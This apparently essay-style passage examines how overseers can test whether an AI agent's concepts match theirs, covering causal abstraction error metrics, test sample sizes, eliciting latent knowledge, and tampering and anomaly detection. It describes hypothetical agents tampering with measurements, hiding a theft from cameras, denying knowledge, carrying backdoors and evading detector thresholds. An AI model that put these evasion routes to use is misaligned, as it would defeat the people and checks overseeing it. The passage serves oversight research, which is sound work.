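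If the hypothesis is right, a capable AI's internal terms can express most human concepts faithfully and compactly. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth (2024) guesses that Yudkowsky rejects the hypothesis. On the view he attributes to Yudkowsky, a faithful translation of a human concept would be very long in the AI's terms, so developers would need extreme precision to instil it, and any flaw would become fatal once a powerful system optimised hard enough. Wentworth gives this view a probability of perhaps 10–20%, and considers a 99% chance of doom reasonable if it is true.

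Yudkowsky makes a stronger claim about concepts in his own list. He calls AI "utterly alien on a staggering scale" and says that very likely nothing inside GPT-3 would translate well into human thought. He gives no argument there about how long a translation would be.

Several other items on the MIRI list would still apply even if AI systems shared all our concepts. Yudkowsky argues that nobody knows how to train a system so that its goals refer to things in the world instead of to its sensor inputs and rewards. He also argues that contact with reality corrects an agent's false beliefs but not a goal that only looks right on the training cases. And he expects many safety properties to break at about the same time during a rapid gain in ability, which would leave an overseer little chance to recheck them one by one.

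Replying to Wentworth in 2024, Yudkowsky took a more moderate position. He said it wouldn't surprise him to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expected concepts about possible actions to differ more, and what he called reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them, to differ most. For example, an AI that experiences nothing like effort might have no concept of "easy to understand". He considered human values and corrigibility (the willingness to accept correction) heavily reflective.

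Yudkowsky also guessed that more of their disagreement was about whether machine learning can reliably aim an AI at any intended target, even when a compact translation exists. Wentworth doubted that they disagreed about this, because he doesn't expect such training to aim an AI reliably either. Their remaining disagreement about concepts is mostly about which ones carry over to the AI. If Yudkowsky's 2024 view is right, "temperature" is fairly safe to use in a rule, while "harm" is riskier because it depends on what people value and on which default they have in mind.

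One commenter objected that human values are part of the environment of any AI that has to predict people. Modelling people as pursuing goals is an efficient way to predict them, so the AI should represent those goals fairly explicitly.

The objection came after Yudkowsky's reply. It is a good objection but a limited one, because an agent can represent what people value without acting on it, as the replays of Mythos 5's attack suggest.

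The thread also discusses Wentworth's example of an AI that models the whole world as quantum fields. Such a system could pass an exam by predicting which marks on paper lead the grader to award points, without reasoning in the grader's concepts. A sceptic replied that it could predict just as well what people would call "acceptable", and so could follow rules that use the word. Another commenter answered that this works only while there is a real person to predict. When nobody reviews an act, the system has to rely on a stand-in for the overseer's judgment that it learned during training. The stand-in matched people's answers on the cases they reviewed, but no one can tell from those cases whether it matches elsewhere.

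### What trained networks have in common

Comparisons of existing networks give some evidence about how much their concepts overlap. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which is that as networks become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when one network learns from images and another from text.

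Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that part of the apparent convergence came from how researchers measured it. Under many common measures, unrelated networks look more alike the more numbers they use to represent each input. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. For two networks of 24 layers, that means picking the highest of 576 scores, which could be high by chance.

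To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled how inputs were paired between the two networks, recomputed the best match many times, and counted only the similarity above what shuffling produced. Most of the convergence on global measures disappeared. The networks were still similar in which inputs lay closest to a given input, but not in the distances to them.

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) suspected that this comparison had mixed up two questions: whether a measure is local or global, and whether it uses distances. They built a global measure that ignores distances. For each network, it links all the inputs into the tree with the smallest total length, then counts the links that two networks' trees share. Agreement on this measure also generally rose with the networks' capability, but it faded as they required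 the lengths of the shared links to match more closely. The middle of their three settings was so strict that a 10% difference in length reduced a link's weight to less than 0.0001, so the networks may still have roughly similar distances.

A rule with a limit needs more than shared neighbours, because two agents could agree on which rooms resemble each other and still draw the line between "warm" and "burning" at different temperatures. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also objects to the hypothesis on the grounds that similar structure leaves open what a representation is about. On records from the years of central heating, a network that tracked the average temperature would match one that tracked the hottest spot on all of these measures.

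The hypothesis also predicts that more capable networks will come to resemble the human brain, which is more relevant to what an overseer wants to know. *The Platonic Brain* (2026) argues that researchers first need to establish whether models trained on EEG (recordings of the brain's electrical activity) converge with one another.

Theory gives a further reason to expect some overlap. *General agents contain world models* (2025) describes an earlier proof that an agent that can adapt to a large enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. An agent that copes with blocked fans and broken heaters must therefore have learned what heats what. But it may store this knowledge in variables that people have no words for.

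Some machine concepts are new to people. In 2023 researchers reported extracting concepts from AlphaZero, a program that had learned chess by playing against itself, and selecting ones that didn't appear in human games. They showed four grandmasters positions that illustrated these concepts, and the grandmasters became better at finding AlphaZero's moves in new positions of the same kind. So people can learn a concept from examples even when it has no human name. But the researchers had discarded concepts that they couldn't teach to another network, so the result doesn't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn.

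An agent with such a concept can get around a rule even though it still represents the rule's terms perfectly. Suppose the agent in the room discovers a pattern of air currents that dries laundry quickly by blowing fumes from the boiler into the hallway. "Room temperature" and "hottest spot" still mean what they did before, and the agent keeps both within their limits. The overseer could learn to recognise the pattern and add it to the rule, but only after somebody notices that the agent is using it.

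## Tests that detect a broken correspondence

The overseer's model of the two-heater room would pass many reasonable tests. The equation P = M fits every record from the years of central heating, and a probe could read both temperatures from the raw data without error. To learn which tests detect this kind of fault, researchers need systems whose correct high-level model they already know, along with versions they have deliberately broken.

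*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* provides ten systems that each pair a detailed simulation with an accepted high-level model. For instance, one pairs colliding particles with a gas law, another pairs individual predators and prey with equations for their populations, and a third pairs the transistors of the MOS 6502 processor with its instruction set. The researchers then broke the correspondence in each pair in one or more ways. For example, they made one bit of the processor's main register stick at 0 and multiplied the prey's reproduction rate in the population equations by 1.5. For a circuit that adds two numbers, they changed the high-level model so that it got an internal carry wrong and then corrected the error, which left the final sum right.

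They scored the valid and broken pairs with more than thirty metrics of four kinds:

- Observational metrics compare the two models' outputs on ordinary inputs.
- Functional metrics compare how the outputs respond when the inputs change.
- Information-theoretic metrics include how well a probe can read the concepts from the detailed state.
- Causal metrics compare the two models after someone sets variables inside them.

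A good metric had to give valid pairs an error of at most 0.10 and broken pairs at least 0.15, where 0 means no error. Only causal metrics did this reliably, and in the hardest cases, only those that also intervened on unmapped variables did. Other metrics struggle with cases like the adder, whose broken model gives the right sum for every input, so comparing sums can't expose it.

### The Causal Abstraction Error

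The metric that did best is the Causal Abstraction Error, or CAE:

CAE = average over j, i and u of d( τ(M_L(u, i)), M_H(τ_U(u), j) )

Here j is a randomly chosen high-level act, i is a random implementation of j, u is a random context, and d is the distance between the two resulting descriptions. Apart from the averaging, the main new feature is that some of the random acts also disturb unmapped variables. Suppose the two-heater room has a fan that the overseer's model leaves out. One evaluation then goes like this:

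1. Choose at random which concepts to set, and to what values. Suppose the result is "set M to 25".
2. Choose at random a heater setting that fits this description, such as one that brings L to 38 and R to 12 in still air.
3. With some fixed probability, also give the unmapped variables random values. Suppose this switches the fan off.
4. Run the detailed model and translate the outcome, which gives M = 25 and P = 38.
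5. Run the overseer's model with "set M to 25" alone, because it has no variable for the fan. It gives M = 25 and P = 25.
6. Record the distance, which is 13 degrees.
7. Repeat with new random choices and average the distances.

If the overseer was right to leave the fan out, switching it off changes none of the concepts, and step 3 adds nothing to the error.

A tester can also work from the bottom up, choosing L and R first and calculating M from them. Both methods give zero error in the same cases, but their nonzero errors can differ in size. In the room without a fan, if every possible value is equally likely at each step, the average error is 5 degrees when M is chosen first and 6.7 degrees when L and R are chosen first. The second figure is higher because choosing L and R first produces fewer averages near 5 or 45, where the halves can't differ much. Two CAE scores are therefore comparable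 only if the testers sampled in the same way.

### Six planted faults

The researchers also built six small models, each with one subtle fault. This table shows which faults three of the causal metrics detected:

| Planted fault | Interchange intervention accuracy | CAE without acts on unmapped variables | Full CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unmapped food supply changes the number of prey | Missed | Missed | Detected |
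| Two unmapped variables can switch the output on | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| An intermediate value is wrong, but a later step corrects for it | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| The model includes an effect that doesn't exist | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| A threshold is wrong only for a value that ordinary inputs never produce | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| The model leaves out a real effect | Missed | Detected | Detected |

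In the second model, the output switches on if a middle variable is on or if two unmapped variables differ. The unmapped variables are normally equal, so changing the inputs or the middle variable can't reveal this second path, and neither can setting both unmapped variables to 1. To find it, the tester has to set them to different values.

Interchange intervention accuracy, the usual score for concepts located inside a neural network, detected only two of the six faults. It compares only final outputs, so it misses a wrong intermediate value when a later step compensates for the error. An overseer who plans to monitor that intermediate value needs a test that compares it directly.

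The evidence for disturbing unmapped variables comes mainly from the first two small models, because most of the ten larger systems have none. In the model with the wrong threshold, disturbing these variables made the valid version look worse too, so the fault took longer to detect. The people who designed the CAE also designed the faults used to test it. They suggest that future versions of the benchmark include systems from other researchers and possibly blind evaluations.

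The CAE is also computed for a given translation map, so a contrived map can still pass, much as flexible maps made it possible to match algorithms to networks with random weights.

### Why 30 interventions can be enough

For most of the systems, 30 random interventions were enough to distinguish the broken version from the valid one almost every time. The gas needed more interventions because its simulated measurements vary a lot from run to run.

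A few tests are enough because most of the planted faults affect a large share of random acts. The researchers checked this with a small neural network that ranks the numbers in a list. They compared it with a wrong high-level model that errs only when the first number is the smallest, which happens with probability 1/ℓ in a random list of length ℓ. Detecting the error 95% of the time took about 2.5ℓ interventions. The number of tests needed therefore depends on how rare the error is. A larger network doesn't need more tests unless the error is also rarer, but an error that affects one act in a million takes millions of tests to find.

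An overseer can also use the CAE to find where a concept stops being reliable. In a thin gas, the ideal gas law had an error of 0.023, and the van der Waals equation, which allows for the size of the particles and the attraction between them, had an error of 0.014. As the gas became denser, the ideal gas law's error rose steadily, while the van der Waals equation stayed accurate up to higher densities. At high density, both failed almost completely. An overseer could use the same kind of sweep to find how much the temperatures of a room's two halves can differ before "room temperature" stops being safe to use in a rule.

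### Testing the two-heater room

Suppose the overseer tests the equation P = M in four ways. In the last three, the heaters are set to give an average of 25 degrees, and every split between L = 5, R = 45 and L = 45, R = 5, in steps of one degree, is equally likely. These are the average errors:

| Test | Average error in degrees |
|---|---|
| Heat both halves equally, to a different temperature each time | 0 |
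| Keep M at 25 and vary the split, with no fan | 10.2 |
| Keep M at 25 and vary the split, with the fan always on | 0 |
| Keep M at 25 and vary the split, with the fan off in half the tests | 5.1 |

Tests with balanced heating never reveal the fault, however many temperatures they cover, because they vary only the concept, temperature, and not how it is produced. When there is no fan and the tester varies the split, 40 of the 41 splits reveal the fault, so two tests are almost always enough.

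The tester sees no error if the fan is always on. The tester can find out how much the rule depends on the fan only by also testing with it off.

None of these tests would detect the charcoal burner. Its carbon monoxide changes neither M nor P, so the CAE is zero even if the tester varies the amount of gas at random. To find this kind of failure, the overseer has to compare full outcomes that share a description and ask people whether they would accept all of them. That works only if somebody thinks to measure the carbon monoxide or notices its effects.

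### What a clean result proves

Suppose the overseer runs 30 independent tests and none of them fails. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this is (1 − p)³⁰. That probability falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

The tests therefore rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 9.5%. An agent that heats the room once a day could still burn someone about 35 times a year.

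More tests lower this limit, which is close to 3/n when the number of tests n is large:

| Tests without a failure | Failure rates excluded at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | Above 9.5% |
| 300 | Above 1% |
| 3,000 | Above 0.1% |
| 3 million | Above one in a million |

The limit applies only to acts sampled the same way as the tests. After 3,000 clean tests with balanced heating, the overseer knows that balanced heating is safe but knows nothing about an agent that heats the halves differently.

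The k-fold bound derived earlier also applies here. If an agent may use some acts 10 times as often as the tests did, 30 clean tests limit its failure rate only to 95%. The overseer needs about 3,000 clean tests to lower that limit to 1%.

Test results likewise depend on the surroundings. Tests with the windows shut don't show what happens when they are open. If failures happen only on cold days, 30 tests on one mild afternoon are not independent and may provide little more evidence than one.

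With a thermometer on each wall, the overseer can audit a random sample of the agent's real acts, so the sample reflects the agent's own choices rather than a guess about its habits. But the result becomes out of date when the agent changes its policy, and it is misleading if the agent can tell in advance which acts the overseer will audit.

### Searching for bad implementations

Random tests are unlikely to find a rare failure, even one an agent could easily produce. Suppose a building has 20 switches with two positions each, and one of the 1,048,576 combinations sends boiler fumes into a bedroom. Thirty random tests have about a 0.003% chance of including that combination.

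A search uses the result of each test to choose the next one. If each switch in the dangerous position lets slightly more fumes through, the tester can flip one switch at a time and keep each change that raises the reading. This finds the dangerous combination in at most 21 tests. But if no fumes escape until all 20 switches are in the dangerous position, every other combination gives the same reading, and the search does no better than trying combinations at random.

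An agent that seeks the outcome, or something that tends to come with it, may carry out the same search itself. *ConfGuard* (2026) shows the difference this makes, using AI agents that decide when machines need maintenance. A standard anomaly detector flagged every case where an attacker altered the sensor data in a fixed way. When the attacker knew the detector's threshold and chose alterations that stayed below it, the detector failed on about half of the healthy cases. An overseer who tested the detector only against the fixed alteration would have given it a perfect score.

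A search can show how bad an act can get but not how often the agent will choose it, and an unsuccessful search may have covered the wrong cases. A random sample estimates how often failures happen but can easily miss the worst one. An overseer needs both, unless there are few enough implementations to try them all. The CAE benchmark used only random sampling, and its designers leave adaptive methods to future work.

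### When nobody can check the answer

Each of these tests compares a prediction with what happened. So the tester has to know the true outcome, but an agent may be able to interfere with the instruments that record it.

The AI that guards a diamond in the example from Christiano and colleagues has this ability. It searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people, so it may pick a plan that lets a thief take the diamond and puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. To predict the video, its predictor must have taken the picture into account. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting the system to report such facts.

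The obvious approach is to train a reporter, an extra part of the network that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People provide the correct answers in simple cases that they fully understand. Two very different reporters would get all of those cases right:

- A direct translator converts the predictor's own picture of events into human concepts.
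- A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video.

When a picture hides the theft, the direct translator answers no and the human simulator answers yes. Training may even favour the human simulator, because it also reproduces any mistakes in people's answers. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them, because a capable system may find plans that fool every camera.

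The overseer can't solve this with a larger sample of the same kind because, as with balanced heating, the two hypotheses predict the same result in every test the overseer knows how to run.

Researchers can study the problem by training a model to give wrong answers to questions whose right answers they know. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contained the name Bob. For example, when an addition problem names Bob, the model accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high.

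"Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models" trained probes on easy questions with the name Alice in the prompt and tested them on hard questions with the name Bob. In Alice's prompts, the true answer and the model's answer are the same, so a probe could have learned to track either. In the middle layers, the probes mostly tracked the truth even when the model's answer to a Bob prompt was wrong. The best method recovered 75% of the performance gap between a probe that follows Bob's answers and one that follows the truth.

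This result is encouraging because a simple probe found something like a direct translator when the training data allowed both kinds of reporter. But the test was fairly easy. The models had probably learned many of the true answers before anyone trained them to make Bob's mistakes, and their hidden knowledge was about ordinary questions, such as sums, rather than plans that no human can follow.

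Later work tries other ways of getting at what a model knows:

- Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a fact, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. The most effective technique was to write the beginning of the model's reply and let the model continue.
- *MechELK* (2026) looks for activations that may hold the knowledge, tests whether they have a causal role, and then steers the model to reveal it. It identified hidden knowledge in 78.3% of cases where the model's answer was wrong or evasive.
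- *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model to report what the model knows, instead of training an outside decoder.
- *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a model under oversight of varying quality, so that developers can later ask it to behave as if an ideal evaluator were watching.

These methods could help an overseer discover that something is wrong, but none of these results shows that a reporter would be honest about a fact nobody can verify. The overseer also can't tell from a 78% success rate which cases belong to the other 22%. A model trained under a range of evaluators might learn to satisfy the best evaluator it has encountered, and could still exploit that evaluator's errors.

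### Detecting tampering and anomalies

The overseer may not need a complete answer about the diamond if a detector can warn that the measurements are unreliable. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) defines the task using two sets of examples. In the trusted set, people understand the situation well enough to know that every measurement is correct. In the untrusted set, the measurements may all look good because somebody tampered with them, and the detector's designer doesn't know in which examples this happened.

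One of the four datasets contains short computer programs that protect or steal a "diamond" stored in a list. Three checks measure whether the diamond is still there, but a program can steal it and change all three checks so that they still indicate it is present. The other datasets concern stories about an AI that may fake its profits, properties of rewritten texts, and functions that pass their tests but may still be wrong.

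One detection method trains a probe on cases in which the measurements disagree. If two measurements report a diamond and a third doesn't, somebody may have tampered with the first two and missed the third. Once the probe can recognise such cases, it is applied where all three measurements report a diamond. The method depends on failed tampering attempts that leave traces. An agent that tampers with every measurement or with none provides no such examples.

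They scored the detectors by AUROC, which here is the probability that a detector rates a genuine success as more genuine than a fake one. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect. The new methods beat simple ones on the diamonds, the stories and the texts, but not on the functions. On the stories, some simple methods scored well below 0.5, which means they tended to rate fake profits as more genuine than real ones.

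Mechanistic anomaly detection is a broader approach that looks for outputs a model produces by an unusual internal process, whether or not anyone tampered with a measurement. Mallen and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.95 for distinguishing Bob's hard questions from Alice's. But every trusted example contained the name Alice, so a detector could do well just by checking whether the name was missing.

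*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) made the test harder by using 16 names for the correct character and 16 for the mistaken one, with new names in the final test. Detection was usually worse, and no detector worked well on every model and task. One of the best methods averaged 0.94 on a Mistral model but only 0.79 on a Llama model, even though it could also learn from unlabelled test cases. On Llama's non-arithmetic tasks, average scores were all below 0.8, and many were close to chance.

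The newest results are better, but they come from a different kind of test. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) start with examples on which a model is known to behave normally. They make many small random changes to the model's weights and record how its errors on these examples rise and fall. If a new output depends on the same internal process, its error should rise and fall with theirs, so the method flags outputs whose errors don't.

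The tests of this method mainly used backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. Across seven attacks on image models, the method had an average effectiveness rating of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the next best. On language models, its AUROC was at least 0.98 for several types of backdoor, including in models trained to hide the trigger from detectors that examine activations. These results make it the strongest of the anomaly detectors discussed here, but researchers planted the backdoors. Tampering that an agent learns in ordinary training may share more of the mechanisms that produce its normal behavior, which would make the two harder to tell apart.

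Such a detector also depends on its trusted examples. If the agent in the two-heater room has always heated the left half more, and the overseer trusted those days because M was 25, then a hot left wall counts as normal and raises no alarm. A harmless new way of drying laundry might raise one. An alarm is therefore a reason to inspect the room, preferably with a thermometer the agent can't reach, but it doesn't establish that the agent broke the rule.

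### Which test for which failure

No single test covers every way the correspondence can break. The overseer can combine these:

| Failure | Test that can reveal it | What the test misses |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer's model predicts the wrong effect | Measure the CAE on random acts, varying the implementation | Failures rarer than about 3 in n tests, and acts outside the sample |
| An unmapped variable changes a concept | Disturb the unmapped variables separately | Variables that are missing from the detailed model too |
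| A rare implementation causes a large error | Search for the worst implementation | Failures that give no sign until every part is in place |
| Two outcomes share a description, but only one is acceptable | Ask people to compare the full outcomes | Harms that nobody measures or notices |
| The overseer reclassifies acts after seeing the outcome, so the rule can't fail | Fix the classification in advance and count every failed prediction | Acts that the classification doesn't cover |
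| The labelling function misreads the situation | Compare its labels with an independent measurement, and check how much uncertainty the inputs remove | Errors in situations that the agent seeks out but the sample lacks |
| A flexible map finds a concept that the network doesn't use | Repeat the search on a copy with random weights, and test the map on unfamiliar inputs | Other concepts that agree on all the tested inputs |
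| The agent knows the rule's terms but acts on something else | Change the concept and record the act, not just the answer | Behaviour that differs when the agent suspects a test |
| The agent interferes with the measurements | Use tampering and anomaly detectors, and question the agent about what it knows | Tampering that looks like normal operation, and reporters that repeat what people would believe |
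| The agent or the world changes after the tests | Repeat the tests after retraining or a change in the surroundings | Changes that nobody notices, and failures between tests |
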